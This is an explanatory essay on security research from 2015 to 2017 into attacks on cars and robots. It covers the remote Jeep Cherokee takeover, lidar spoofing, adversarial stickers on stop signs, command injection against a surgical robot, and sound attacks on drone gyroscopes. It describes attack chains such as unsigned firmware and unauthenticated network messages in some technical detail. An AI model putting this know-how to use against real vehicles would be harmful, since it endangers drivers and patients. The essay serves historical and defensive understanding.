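# Attacks on autonomous vehicles and robots in the mid-2010s, and the idea of AI security

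## How cars and robots of the mid-2010s could be attacked

Between 2015 and 2017, several groups of security researchers showed that people with no authority over a car or robot could change how it moved or what its software detected in front of it. One pair took control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network. Another group made a laser distance sensor detect objects that did not exist. A third put stickers on a stop sign so that sign-recognition software labeled it as a speed limit. Around the same time, researchers ran similar experiments on surgical robots, drones and factory arms. Machines like these are cyber-physical systems, meaning that their software senses and moves things in the physical world, so a software error can cause a collision.

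The attacks seem to support the view that AI security consists of keeping unauthorised people from manipulating an AI system, called here the outside-attacker picture. Whether the attacks helped to form this view is a historical question, separate from whether the view describes them well. Both questions depend on technical details, such as where the attacker got in and how much of the driving the machine did.

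### Sense, interpret, act

Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues divide an automated vehicle's operation into three phases in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, the paper that describes the laser-sensor attack. The vehicle first senses its surroundings, then interprets the raw data, merging the output of several sensors into one representation of the road. Finally it acts, which may mean doing nothing, warning the driver, or sending a command to the brakes or steering.

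Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign. A camera turns the light from the sign into an array of pixels. Software finds the sign in the image and labels it, a planning program works out that the car has to stop, and a message goes to the small computer that controls the brakes.

Robots follow much the same chain. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a kind of survey) by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviews 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, and describes one shared design that runs from perception to control. The emphasis differs by machine. A self-driving car typically checks its position against a detailed map because it has to know which lane it is in. A drone depends heavily on motion sensors to stay level, and its lowest-level controller may run 400 times a second.

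*SoK* (2026), a later survey of the same kind, describes a pipeline in which each module relies on the correctness of the output before it. An error near the start can therefore affect how the vehicle moves. But Zhang and colleagues stress that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm by the whole system. A second sensor may outweigh the false reading, or the false object may appear too far away to trigger the brakes. Much of the later dispute about these attacks concerns whether fooling one component leads to harm by the whole system.

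An attacker can interfere with the computers and network that carry commands, the physical input to a sensor, or the learned model that interprets that input.

### The network that carries commands

An electronic control unit (ECU) is a small computer in a vehicle that runs one function, such as the brakes or the power steering. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, cites an estimate that a luxury car of around 2011 could have up to 70 ECUs. The units exchange messages over a shared internal network called the controller area network (CAN) bus. The German manufacturer Bosch began work on it in 1983, and engineers have since used it in lifts, medical devices and robots as well as cars.

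*Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) gives some everyday examples of this traffic. In one car, the anti-lock braking system reports the vehicle's speed over the bus, and the radio uses it to adjust the volume. The radio also plays the turn signal's clicking as a sound effect when it receives a message that the signal is on.

Every unit on a bus can receive every message. A message has a label, which usually indicates its type, and at most eight bytes of content. A checksum detects corruption by electrical noise, but in the basic form of CAN nothing in the message proves who sent it, so a forged speed report with a correct checksum looks exactly like a genuine one. Bosch designed the network for speed and reliability. As Foster and Koscher point out, the standard offers no protection against malicious behaviour by a device already on the bus.

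The attacker still needs a way in. One candidate is the head unit, the dashboard computer that runs the radio, navigation and internet connection. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee partly because its head unit sat on both of the car's CAN buses. One bus linked the brakes, steering and transmission, and the other linked such things as the doors, the heated seats and the air conditioning. (Getting from the head unit to the buses took further work.)

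A network message can turn a car's steering wheel because of driver assistance, meaning functions that help a human driver who remains responsible. The Jeep could keep its distance from the car ahead, brake before a collision, adjust the steering when it drifted out of its lane, and park with little help. Lane keeping and parking require the steering unit to accept commands over the network, so these features, added for safety and convenience, also gave attackers a way to command the steering.

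An attack at this point does not have to deceive a sensor or a learned model, because the brake unit may act on a forged message regardless of what the camera recorded.

### The physical input of a sensor

Lidar is a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. If a pulse returns after a time *t*, the object that reflected it is at a distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. A pulse reflected by a wall 30 metres away returns after about 200 billionths of a second. The lidar that Petit and colleagues tested, an ibeo LUX 3, had a maximum range of 200 metres, so it had to keep detecting reflections for at least 1.33 millionths of a second after each pulse.

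Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it treats as real. If a pulse from another laser reaches a lidar while it is waiting for echoes, the lidar can register the pulse as an echo. The pulse's arrival time determines how far away the false object appears.

This weakness is harder to remove than the one in the CAN bus. Engineers can, in principle, attach a cryptographic proof of origin to a network message, but not to light that bounces off a wall. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, in *Taxonomy and challenges of out-of-band signal injection attacks and defenses*, write that the conversion of a physical quantity into a sensor's internal signal "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". Designers can still compare one sensor with another or make false signals harder to time. Few had done either, judging by an article in *Communications of the ACM*. It reports that billions of sensors in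 use were designed without protection against deliberate physical manipulation, most likely because nobody yet understood the risk.

### The learned model

The software that recognises road signs learns from labelled pictures and comes in two forms. A classifier labels an image already cropped to one object, such as a close-up of a stop sign. A detector finds and labels the objects in a whole street scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that this difference matters because the camera on a moving car captures whole scenes, so the car needs a detector. They concluded that an attack on a sign classifier poses no particular threat by itself.

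An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a learned model gets it wrong. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the sticker experiments, gives the standard definition. Let *f* be a classifier and *x* an image whose true label is *y*. An adversarial example *x′* is an image close to *x*, by some chosen measure of distance, for which *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks the wrong label *y\**, such as "speed limit 45", and alters the image so that *f*(*x′*) = *y\**.

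How an attacker finds such an image depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they have full knowledge of the target model and can calculate which changes will push its output towards the wrong label. In a black-box attack, they lack that knowledge, but one option is a transfer attack, in which they design the alteration on one model and use it against the target. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), for example, Eykholt's group showed that stickers designed against one detector also fooled a different one in many frames of a video.

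In the sticker experiments, the camera correctly records a stop sign with stickers on it, and the model then mislabels the picture. In lidar spoofing, the data are already false when they leave the sensor. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on large general-purpose AI models, sorts attacks by which of twelve boundaries the attacker crosses first, and puts physical patches and false lidar signals under the same one. That is reasonable if the aim is to find where an attacker enters. But it hides the fact that lidar spoofing would work just as well against a machine with no learned model, which matters for judging whether it is an attack on AI at all.

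### What the attackers could reach, and what they attacked

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they know and can reach, and what they want. Early research on cars shows how much can depend on it. In 2010 a team from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, affected a car's engine and brakes by sending messages onto its internal network. Critics replied that the team had assumed an attacker with physical access to the car, who could simply cut the brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues, who included members of the same team, agreed that the criticism was justified. They then dropped the assumption and got into a car through a doctored music file, through Bluetooth and through its built-in mobile phone connection. This change in the threat model made the result alarming, even though an attacker on the network could do much the same things as before.

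Each of the three demonstrations from 2015 to 2017 has an attacker outside the machine. They differ in almost everything else.

| Attack | Where it enters | What the attacker can reach | What the attacker knows | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep takeover (Valasek and Miller) | Command network | The car's mobile phone connection, from any distance | Details learned by studying a car of the same model | A 2014 Jeep Cherokee with a human driver |
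| Lidar spoofing (Petit and colleagues) | Sensor input | The sensor's field of view, from the roadside or another vehicle | What the sensor does, but not its inner workings | One lidar unit, indoors |
| Altered stop sign (Eykholt and colleagues) | Learned model | The sign, but no part of the car | Everything about the classifier | Two classifiers that the researchers built themselves |

None of the three targets was a self-driving car in service. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from level 0 to level 5, at which the system does all the driving a human could do. The Jeep belongs near the bottom of that scale because a person drove it, with some help. Petit and colleagues also attacked a camera, the Mobileye C2-270, which warns a driver about pedestrians, short following distances and lane departures. They note that its maker did not sell it for full automation.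 They ran all their tests in a laboratory and left the effects on a complete vehicle's driving decisions to future work. Eykholt and colleagues did use a moving car, at up to 20 miles per hour, but only to carry a smartphone that filmed the sign. They cropped the images and ran the classifier on them afterwards, so the results did not affect the car.

### Security as one of four problems

While security researchers were taking cars apart, a group of AI researchers was sorting out what could go wrong with AI systems in general. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a text that accompanied an open letter in 2015 and appeared in *AI Magazine* the same year, divide the technical work of making AI robust into four areas:

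- **Verification** is the problem of proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). An example is a mathematical proof that an operating system's core matches its specification.
- **Validity** is the problem of ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements does not behave badly anyway ("Did I build the right system?"). A robot vacuum cleaner with instructions to collect as much dirt as possible may empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again.
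- **Security** is the problem of preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties".
- **Control** is the problem of keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running, for instance when an automated car hands the driving back to a person.

The definition of security excludes accidents, because nobody intended them, and harm by an owner, operator or manufacturer, who is authorised to change the system. Liu and colleagues draw a similar line between security and safety. If a robot misperceives an obstacle on its own, that is a safety failure. If somebody causes the same error with a printed patch, Liu and colleagues call it a "security-induced safety failure", even though the collision may be identical.

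### Timeline, 2015 to 2017

- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that Tegmark leads, holds a conference on the future of AI and publishes the open letter. More than 8,000 people go on to sign it.
- **21 July 2015:** Fortune (2015) and other outlets pick up a report in *Wired*, whose reporter Andy Greenberg sat at the wheel of a Jeep on a highway while Miller and Valasek controlled it from miles away.
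- **August 2015:** Miller and Valasek present the work at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. By then Fiat Chrysler has recalled 1.4 million vehicles, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015).
- **November 2015:** Petit and colleagues present their lidar and camera attacks at Black Hat's European conference.
- **March 2016:** The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) warns the public about remote attacks on vehicles, in IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*.
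- **July 2016:** Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio report that adversarial images can still fool a classifier after someone prints them and views them through a phone camera.
- **July 2017:** Eykholt and colleagues release the first version of their road-sign experiments.
- **October 2017:** Lu and colleagues report that two standard detectors recognise the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.
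- **December 2017:** Eykholt's group reports new stickers that hide a stop sign from a detector, YOLOv2, until the camera is close to it.

The research priorities are the earliest item on this list, so if the attacks shaped the idea of AI security as protection against outside attackers, they did so by spreading or strengthening a view that some AI researchers already held. Evidence is needed to establish whether they did, and whether "unauthorised people got in" accurately describes what went wrong with the Jeep, the lidar and the sign classifiers.

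## The remote takeover of a Jeep Cherokee in 2015

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek bought a 2014 Jeep Cherokee and set out to control it remotely without modifying it. Miller was then a security researcher at Twitter, and Valasek directed vehicle security research at IOActive, a consultancy. Their demonstration was the only one of the three best known from 2015 to 2017 that changed the movement of a complete production car with a driver inside. It also answered an objection the car industry had been making for five years.

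### The objection about physical access

The objection goes back to critics of the University of Washington's *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), who pointed out that anyone with physical access to a car could just as well cut the brake lines. The researchers had stopped the engine, falsified the speedometer, and applied or released individual brakes regardless of what the driver did.

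The same group's 2011 study of remote routes should have settled the matter. Checkoway and colleagues worked on a moderately priced sedan, one of between 100,000 and 200,000 built that year. They altered a song file so that it played normally on a PC but made the car's media player send network messages of their choosing. The car's Bluetooth unit answered pairing requests that nobody inside had started, so a laptop could guess the PIN at eight or nine tries a minute. This took about 13.5 hours in one trial, 12.5 hours in another and 15 minutes in a third. They also infected a device that dealers plug into cars for servicing, and showed that the infection could spread to other such devices within range. They could attack the car by phone too, and for one version they needed only a telephone, a music player and earphones to play a sound down the line.

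Each of these routes led to complete control of the car's systems. The car had several CAN buses, but a few control units were connected to more than one and could pass messages between them. Industry experts told the researchers that engineers had often separated the buses for bandwidth and integration, not necessarily for security. In 2025 the paper won the USENIX Security Test of Time Award, UC San Diego reports.

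The objection persisted, probably in part because neither paper named the car or documented the attacks in detail, so no manufacturer had to answer for a particular model. (Miller and Valasek believe that the car in the 2010 paper was a Chevrolet Malibu.) With money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, the pair then studied what an attacker could do after a remote break-in, and reported the results in *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units* (Valasek and Miller, 2014). With laptops wired into a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius, they disabled the Ford's brakes and jerked the Toyota's steering wheel. They published their tools and the exact messages they had sent to the cars. Toyota answered that it and the whole industry concentrated on preventing wireless attacks from outside the vehicle, and added, "We believe our systems are robust and secure."

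The Jeep attack was partly a reply to Toyota. To choose a target, Valasek and Miller compared the designs of many vehicles, looking at how many entry points each had, how easily messages could get from those points to the brakes and steering, and what those units would do on command. The Jeep was one of the three most promising vehicles, and it was within their budget. The attack established little in principle that the 2011 study had not, and the pair write that they already knew a remote break-in was possible. They added a demonstration on a named, unaltered model with a journalist driving, and a published account of every stage.

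### From the phone network to the control units

The attack had four stages, and each worked because the designers of one component had trusted whatever was on the other side of it.

The attack began with the head unit, a system called Uconnect that the supplier Harman made for Fiat Chrysler. Programs inside the unit used a messaging service to pass requests to one another. Such a service is normally used only internally, among programs that are presumably trustworthy, and this one required no password. But it also accepted connections from outside the unit. Miller and Valasek first reached it through the car's Wi-Fi hotspot, which was of little use to an attacker because the signal carried about 32 metres and the pair assumed that most owners did not pay the $34.99 a month for it. They then noticed that the service was also open on the mobile phone connection.

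Miller and Valasek expected the carrier, Sprint, to block traffic between its customers' devices, so they bought miniature base stations of the kind that improve reception in a house and connected to the Jeep through one of them. The base station proved unnecessary because Sprint let any device on its network contact any other, anywhere in the country. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, got a response from the Jeep in St. Louis. The attacker had to be on Sprint's network too, so an ordinary computer elsewhere on the internet could not have reached the Jeep. The attack depended both on Harman's software accepting connections from unknown devices and on Sprint's network allowing those devices to reach it.

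Taking control of the head unit was the easiest stage. The pair found a programming mistake that would have let them run their own commands, but they did not need it, because one of the functions available through the messaging service was designed to run any command it received. From the head unit they could read the car's location, set the fan, change the radio station and turn up the volume. They could also disable the radio's knobs so that the driver could not turn the volume down.

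They still could not control the brakes, because the head unit's main processor could not send CAN messages. A second chip sent them, but its software had no function for relaying messages chosen by an attacker, so the pair replaced that software. The main processor could install updates on the second chip, and the chip did not check for a cryptographic signature, a code that only the manufacturer can produce and that proves an update is genuine. Updates normally required a USB stick in the car, which a remote attacker cannot supply, but the pair found a way to run the update without one. Working out how the chip's software functioned took several weeks and was the most laborious part of the project.

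A signature check would probably have stopped them here. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) doubts that he and Valasek would have continued if the chip had verified its updates, and thinks they would have published only the takeover of the head unit. This is one attacker's guess about his own patience, and a better-funded group might have persisted. Still, the missing check allowed the attack to become dangerous rather than just a nuisance.

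After rewriting the second chip, they could send any message on either bus, and the control units could not directly detect that it came from the radio. Some message types included a counter and a checksum. The pair worked out the checksum by reverse-engineering the parking-assist unit's software.

The whole attack required no action from the driver beyond switching on the car. Miller adds that it was nearly invisible to the driver and left almost no forensic evidence.

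### What worked at highway speed

In July 2015 Andy Greenberg of *Wired* drove the Jeep onto a highway in St. Louis, knowing that Miller and Valasek would do something to it but not what. According to KPBS's *The Ghost In The Car May Be A Hacker* (2015), he was travelling at 70 miles per hour when cold air blasted from the vents, the radio switched to hip hop at full volume, and the wipers and washer fluid obscured his view. Then the two men, who were miles away, cut the transmission. The accelerator stopped working. The engine's revolutions climbed, but the Jeep lost half its speed and then slowed to a crawl on a long overpass with no shoulder, with a truck coming up behind. Greenberg rolled down an exit ramp and regained full control by switching the ignition off and on.

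Greenberg described the engine revving, so the hackers had not killed it. Some reports said they had, including one by PBS News Hour, which interviewed him. The difference matters because the pair could stop the engine only at low speed.

There are two kinds of CAN message. Normal messages circulate all the time as the car runs. Diagnostic messages usually come from a mechanic's equipment, and they are more powerful because a mechanic has to be able to make a single part do something on request. Most control units ignore diagnostic messages when the car is moving faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour. Valasek and Miller stopped the Jeep's engine with a diagnostic test that shuts off a fuel injector. They disabled the brakes by starting the routine mechanics use to bleed them, which stops the brakes from working while it runs. Because both attacks used diagnostic messages, they worked only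 at low speed.

The limit should not have protected steering and emergency braking, because parking assistance and collision prevention use normal messages, to which it does not apply. But the genuine control unit kept transmitting, so its messages conflicted with the attacker's. When the attacker commanded the brakes to engage, for example, the real collision-prevention unit kept signalling that there was no need. The Prius's brake unit had acted on whichever message arrived more often, so the pair only had to send theirs faster. The Jeep's brake unit detected the conflict and switched collision prevention off, so the driver lost a safety feature but the car did not brake.

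The parking-assist system also shut down when it received conflicting messages. To turn the wheel, the pair first had to stop the unit that sent the real messages, by putting it into its diagnostic mode, and then send their own. Because the first step used a diagnostic message, steering too was possible only at low speed. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), it worked only in reverse at the time of the *Wired* article. CERT, which publishes warnings about software flaws, judged that the cars' safety systems mitigated this type of attack but did not completely prevent it.

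That seems right, but what Miller and Valasek could do in 2015 was partly limited by how much effort they put in. They had spent a full year studying the messages of the Ford and the Toyota and did not want to repeat that work soon. They tried only a few messages on the Jeep, to show that a remote attacker could affect physical systems.

### The follow-up of 2016

A year later they returned to the same Jeep and focused on the messages. In the abstract for their Black Hat talk, *Advanced CAN Injection Techniques for Vehicle Networks* (2016), they acknowledged that safety-critical systems often resist false messages. Most of the work was finding out why the Jeep rejected dangerous commands above 5 miles per hour, and then getting around that restriction.

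The researchers used a new method to silence a control unit, putting it into the mode meant for installing software, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hijack Jeep's Steering, Brakes, Acceleration*. With the genuine unit offline, the other units had no conflict to detect, and the method worked at speed. Fowler (2016), in *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*, describes a video in which the Jeep turns so hard on a country road that it leaves skid marks, and another turn that puts it in a ditch beside a cornfield. The researchers could also slam on the brakes and use the cruise control to make the car speed up.

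| Effect | 2015, over the phone network | 2016, through a port inside the car |
|---|---|---|
| Fans, radio, wipers | At 70 mph | Not reported |
| Transmission cut | At highway speed | Not reported |
| Engine stopped | At low speed | Not reported |
| Brakes | Applied or disabled at low speed | Applied at speed |
| Steering | At low speed, in reverse | At speed |
| Acceleration | Not shown | Through the cruise control |

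The last column needs a large qualification because in 2016 the pair sent their messages through the diagnostic port, a socket inside the car. The objection that the 2015 work had answered therefore applied again. Fiat Chrysler pointed out that the new work included no new way to get into a Jeep remotely, that it required a great deal of time, money and expertise, and that the test car lacked the security software from the previous year's recall. Miller and Valasek replied that the updated software was unlikely to have blocked their attacks.

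Both sides can be right, because they were talking about different stages of the attack. The recall closed the known route from the phone network to the head unit. It did not obviously change how the steering and brake units responded to messages on the bus, and messages from the diagnostic port do not pass through the head unit. Anyone who found another remote way in could have tried the 2016 techniques from there. Miller, looking back, presents steering and braking at speed as the result of further research after the remote break-in. He does not mention the port, which makes the two years' work sound more like a single demonstration than it was.

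### How many vehicles were exposed

The pair also scanned the part of Sprint's network that the vehicles used, to find out how many other cars had the same open service. Vehicles from sixteen combinations of model and year responded, ranging from Ram pickup trucks to Dodge Viper sports cars. The pair did not break into any of them, so they could not be certain that all were vulnerable.

To get from a scan to a total, they borrowed a method from biology. Suppose someone catches *M* fish in a lake, marks them, puts them back, and later catches *C* fish, of which *R* carry a mark. The marked share of the second catch, *R*/*C*, should be close to the marked share of the whole lake, *M*/*N*, so the population *N* is roughly *MC*/*R*. If few marked fish turn up, the lake must hold many. Valasek and Miller used a Bayesian version of this estimate, which makes small corrections and supplies a margin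 of error:

*N* ≈ (*M* − 1)(*C* − 1) / (*R* − 2)

standard deviation ≈ √[ (*M* − 1)(*C* − 1)(*M* − *R* + 1)(*C* − *R* + 1) / ((*R* − 2)²(*R* − 3)) ]

In one scanning session they found 2,695 vehicles, including 21 duplicates based on the cars' identification numbers. They used 2,695 for both *M* and *C*, and 21 for *R*. The estimate is 2,694² / 19, or about 382,000 vehicles, and the standard deviation is (2,694 × 2,675) / (19 × √18), or about 89,400. Their published range of 292,000 to 471,000 is one standard deviation on either side of the estimate.

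The recall covered 1.4 million vehicles, more than eleven standard deviations above the pair's estimate, which they conceded had been "a bit low". Sampling error cannot explain a difference that large. The gap arose partly because the recall included every vehicle that might have been affected, whereas a scan can find only cars that are switched on and connected at the time.

The arithmetic, however, makes the estimate too high. The formula requires two separate catches, but the pair had only one session and entered it twice. Two catches of 2,695 offer 2,695² possible matches. A single catch contains only about half as many pairs, so 21 repeats within it would imply a population of about 173,000. Repeats may also have been unusually rare, because a car changed its network address only when the driver restarted it, and that would inflate the estimate further. The pair acknowledged that their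 set-up did not quite meet the model's assumptions. The estimate suggests that hundreds of thousands of cars were exposed, but its first digit is uncertain.

Unlike cutting a car's brake lines, this attack could affect many cars at once. The pair saw that a program could spread from car to car without anyone's help, with each compromised car scanning for others to attack. They wrote that they found the idea scary and asked their readers not to try it.

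### Disclosure and recall

Miller and Valasek reported the problems to Fiat Chrysler as they found them. By their account the sequence ran as follows:

- **October 2014:** They tell the company that the head unit's messaging service is open and vulnerable.
- **March 2015:** They report that they can reprogram the second chip and send any CAN message, and that they intend to present the work in August.
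- **May 2015:** They report that the service can be reached over the phone network as well as by Wi-Fi.
- **July 2015:** They send advance copies of their paper to Fiat Chrysler, Harman, the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA) and QNX, which makes the head unit's operating system.
- **16 July 2015:** Fiat Chrysler releases a software patch.
- **21 July 2015:** *Wired* publishes Greenberg's article.
- **24 July 2015:** Sprint blocks the traffic that the attack relied on, and Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles.

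(Fiat Chrysler dated the block to 23 July, in a statement that CERT Coordination Center reproduces.)

The company thus had nine months' notice of the open service, but only about two months' notice of the fact that made it a national problem. Levin (2015) reports in *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* that the notice to owners described the patch as an update to improve security, and did not explain that hackers had taken control of a Jeep's functions wirelessly. Owners had to download the update to a USB stick and install it themselves, or take the car to a dealer, because Fiat Chrysler could not yet send software to its cars over the air.

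Sprint's block mattered because it protected patched and unpatched cars alike, without owners having to do anything. After the block, an attacker could reach an unpatched Jeep only from nearby, through the car's Wi-Fi or with a miniature base station. The patch made the head unit refuse incoming connections.

Fiat Chrysler objected to the pair's plan to release some of their code, which it considered dangerous. Valasek argued that more people needed to be working on the problem. Levin thought that having dealt with hackers at all could create a problem for the company, since victims of a later attack could ask why it had not gone straight to the police. But he also understood why its engineers wanted to learn about the flaws as fast as possible.

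The company added that it knew of no unauthorised remote hack of any of its vehicles outside research. The statement may well be true, but it carries less weight than it seems to, because a manufacturer would be unlikely to hear about an attack that leaves almost no evidence. Miller recalls attacking the Jeep hundreds of times and reprogramming its control units dozens of times without the car ever alerting Chrysler.

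### Later takeovers

In 2016 a Chinese group, Keen Security Lab, attacked a Tesla Model S in a very similar way. As in the Jeep, a gateway stood between the head unit and the CAN bus, and the attackers were able to reprogram it because it did not verify its software. Tesla responded by adding signature checks. In 2019 Miller did not know how many other manufacturers had added such checks, or to how many of their control units, because they did not publish this information. They probably did not share it with one another either.

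Miller was also disappointed. He and Valasek had released more than 300 pages of papers and all their tools, hoping that other researchers would follow, but by his count Keen was the only group to produce comparable work. If Miller is right, the release did not draw in the many researchers the pair had hoped for. The evidence from these years also suggests that it did not lead to the attacks Fiat Chrysler had feared.

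Other accounts include more cases. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers behind the 2010 and 2011 studies, refers to multiple remote takeovers of ordinary passenger cars over fifteen years, including control of the drivetrain, brakes and steering. But in *Research Only?* he finds little evidence of similar attacks by criminals or anyone else outside research, and tries to explain this by examining what makes a cyberattack worthwhile for an attacker.

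Cost is presumably part of the reason. The Jeep attack took two experts weeks of work on a single chip, and the result would be hard to sell. Weimerskirch warns in *The Trajectory of Automotive Cybersecurity and the Role of AI* that AI may lower the technical and economic threshold for such attacks, and so increase the number of people capable of them. If it does, the expense of an attack, which Fiat Chrysler cited in its defence in 2016, will reassure owners less than it did then.

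In August 2025, Miller and Valasek, both by then at General Motors, gave a keynote talk titled *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (Miller and Valasek, 2025). It covered how the compromise had happened, what had changed in the industry since, and where the industry was heading.

### The part that driver assistance played

The pair never attacked a learned model. The Jeep's lane-keeping system used a forward-facing camera to detect the painted lines on the road, but they did not show the camera a false line or alter the software that interpreted its images.

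Driver assistance mattered because it let software steer and brake, which was still fairly new. In a 2011 survey of the field, Checkoway and colleagues named the steering and the parking brake as the last controls not run by computer, except in some cars that could partly park themselves. Two or three years later, Miller and Valasek could turn the wheel of a self-parking Prius. They concluded that new attacks become possible as manufacturers add technology to vehicles.

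Miller recommends remedies drawn from office network security. He wants manufacturers to give attackers fewer ways in, verify the code that runs on each unit, keep networks separate, and watch for abnormal traffic. He says that securing cars requires no new fundamental ideas. The Jeep takeover is therefore a poor example of an attack on artificial intelligence, though it clearly shows outsiders getting into a machine.

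The attack is still relevant to more automated vehicles. The Jeep's control units rejected the most dangerous commands at speed, which gave Greenberg much of his protection on the highway. They could do so because a human was driving, but the steering unit of a self-driving car has to accept commands from software at every speed.

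## Attack experiments on surgical robots, drones and factory arms

Software controls every movement of a robot's motors, as it does the steering of a self-driving car. Between 2015 and 2017, three research groups tested how attackers could exploit this in a surgical robot, a drone and a factory arm.

All three machines move by feedback control. Many times a second, a controller compares the motion that somebody has asked for, *r*, with the motion that the sensors report, *y*, and drives the motor according to the difference. In its simplest form,

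*u* = *K*(*r* − *y*)

where *u* is the signal to the motor and *K*, the gain, is a setting that determines how strongly the motor responds. Real controllers add terms for how long an error has lasted and how fast it is changing. An attacker can cause a wrong movement by changing any of the three quantities on the right, and each group happened to change a different one: the commands to the surgical robot, the drone's sensor readings, and the gain of the factory arm.

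### Altering a surgeon's commands

*To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) describes attacks on the Raven II, a two-armed surgical robot that twelve universities used for research. A surgeon controls the robot from a console that can be hundreds of miles away. The attacker had access to the network between the console and the robot, but not to either machine. Twenty engineering students used the robot to move three rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard test for surgeons.

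The console sends about a thousand messages a second, each specifying a small change in an arm's position, rotation or grip. Without delay, the three students whose times appear in the paper finished the task in 33 to 65 seconds. When the researchers delayed these messages and the robot's replies by fractions of a second, the students took between 72 seconds and more than 12 minutes. Bonaci and colleagues put the average slowdown at five times, though the printed times give an average closer to seven. Three people are too few for a reliable average, especially when their times varied so much. With one kind of delay, one student took 555 seconds and another took 87.

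The students coped better with altered commands. The researchers reversed the grippers, rescaled movements and inverted both arms completely. All five students who rated these attacks finished the task, and they adjusted within about a second and a half. But unlike a surgeon, they knew that attacks might come. Random combinations of attacks still made students drop blocks or trigger an emergency stop.

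The Raven's safety software limited how fast and how far the arms could move. If an altered command exceeded these limits, the software capped the current to the motors and the arm slowed noticeably. Position changes within the limits were the hardest to notice, and they got through because the software had no way to detect that a movement was wrong.

The researchers could also take full control of the robot. Each message carried a sequence number, and the robot discarded any message numbered lower than the latest it had received. It treated a modest jump in the numbers as ordinary packet loss. The researchers read one genuine message and sent their own with a higher number, and the robot then discarded the surgeon's commands as out of date.

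A single forged command for a forbidden movement then triggered the software emergency stop, which was there to protect the patient. This halted the whole robot and would stop any operation in progress. By repeating the command, the researchers could prevent anyone from restarting the machine.

Most of these problems could be fixed with little extra computation. The Raven accepted valid messages from any source, which Bonaci and colleagues called almost certainly an oversight. Encrypting the traffic added about 3,000 kilobytes of memory use and no noticeable load on the processor, although they doubted that a robot could encrypt its entire video feed fast enough. They recommended that every remotely operated robot on a public network at least verify who sent each message. This would block forged commands, but an attacker positioned between the operator and the robot could still delay or drop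 genuine ones.

### Disturbing a drone's gyroscope with sound

*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated an attack on drones' gyroscopes that used sound from a loudspeaker, so no change to the network would have stopped it.

A drone stays level by adjusting its rotors based on readings from a gyroscope, a sensor that measures rotation. The gyroscope in a small drone is a chip containing a tiny mass that vibrates along one axis. When the chip rotates, the Coriolis effect pushes the mass sideways, and the chip calculates the rate of rotation from how far the mass moves.

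Like a playground swing, the mass and its supports have a natural frequency at which small, regular pushes build up into a large movement, an effect called resonance. Sound is a regular series of pushes, so a loud tone at the right frequency can shake the mass sideways even when the chip is not rotating. The chip measures the deflection as usual and outputs a false rotation reading.

Son and colleagues played tones of up to 30 kHz at 15 types of gyroscope and found that seven resonated. Whether a gyroscope resonated depended on its mechanical structure. Manufacturers usually try to keep the resonant frequency above 20 kHz, the limit of human hearing, so that everyday noise does not disturb the gyroscope. Three affected types from STMicroelectronics resonated at about 20 kHz or below, mainly on the two axes that measure tilt. Four from InvenSense resonated at higher frequencies, mostly on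 the axis that measures turning left or right.

The eight other types are not necessarily safe. The manufacturers' documents list resonant frequencies for five of them, and the researchers may have missed these because they tested at frequencies too far apart.

To test the effect of false readings in flight, the team built two drones with different gyroscopes, both susceptible to sound, and fixed a small speaker 10 centimetres above each sensor. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its software neither checked nor filtered the readings. The false rotation was so large that the pilot's command had little effect, and the signals to the rotors swung between their permitted minimum and maximum.

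The other drone flew on unaffected. Its gyroscope resonated only on the left-right axis, where the drone also had a magnetometer, in effect an electronic compass, to measure its heading. The false signal did not reach the two axes that kept the drone upright.

A speaker taped to the target is a generous assumption, and the team calculated how far away it could be. Sound weakens with distance according to

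*L* = *L*₀ − 20 log₁₀(*d*/*d*₀)

where *L* is the level in decibels at distance *d* and *L*₀ the level at a reference distance *d*₀. The drone crashed at about 108.5 decibels. The speaker produced 113 decibels at 10 centimetres, so it would have worked from about 17 centimetres. A specialised loudspeaker that produces 140 decibels at one metre would reach 37.6 metres. Nobody tested that figure, which also assumes that the attacker can keep the sound on a moving drone.

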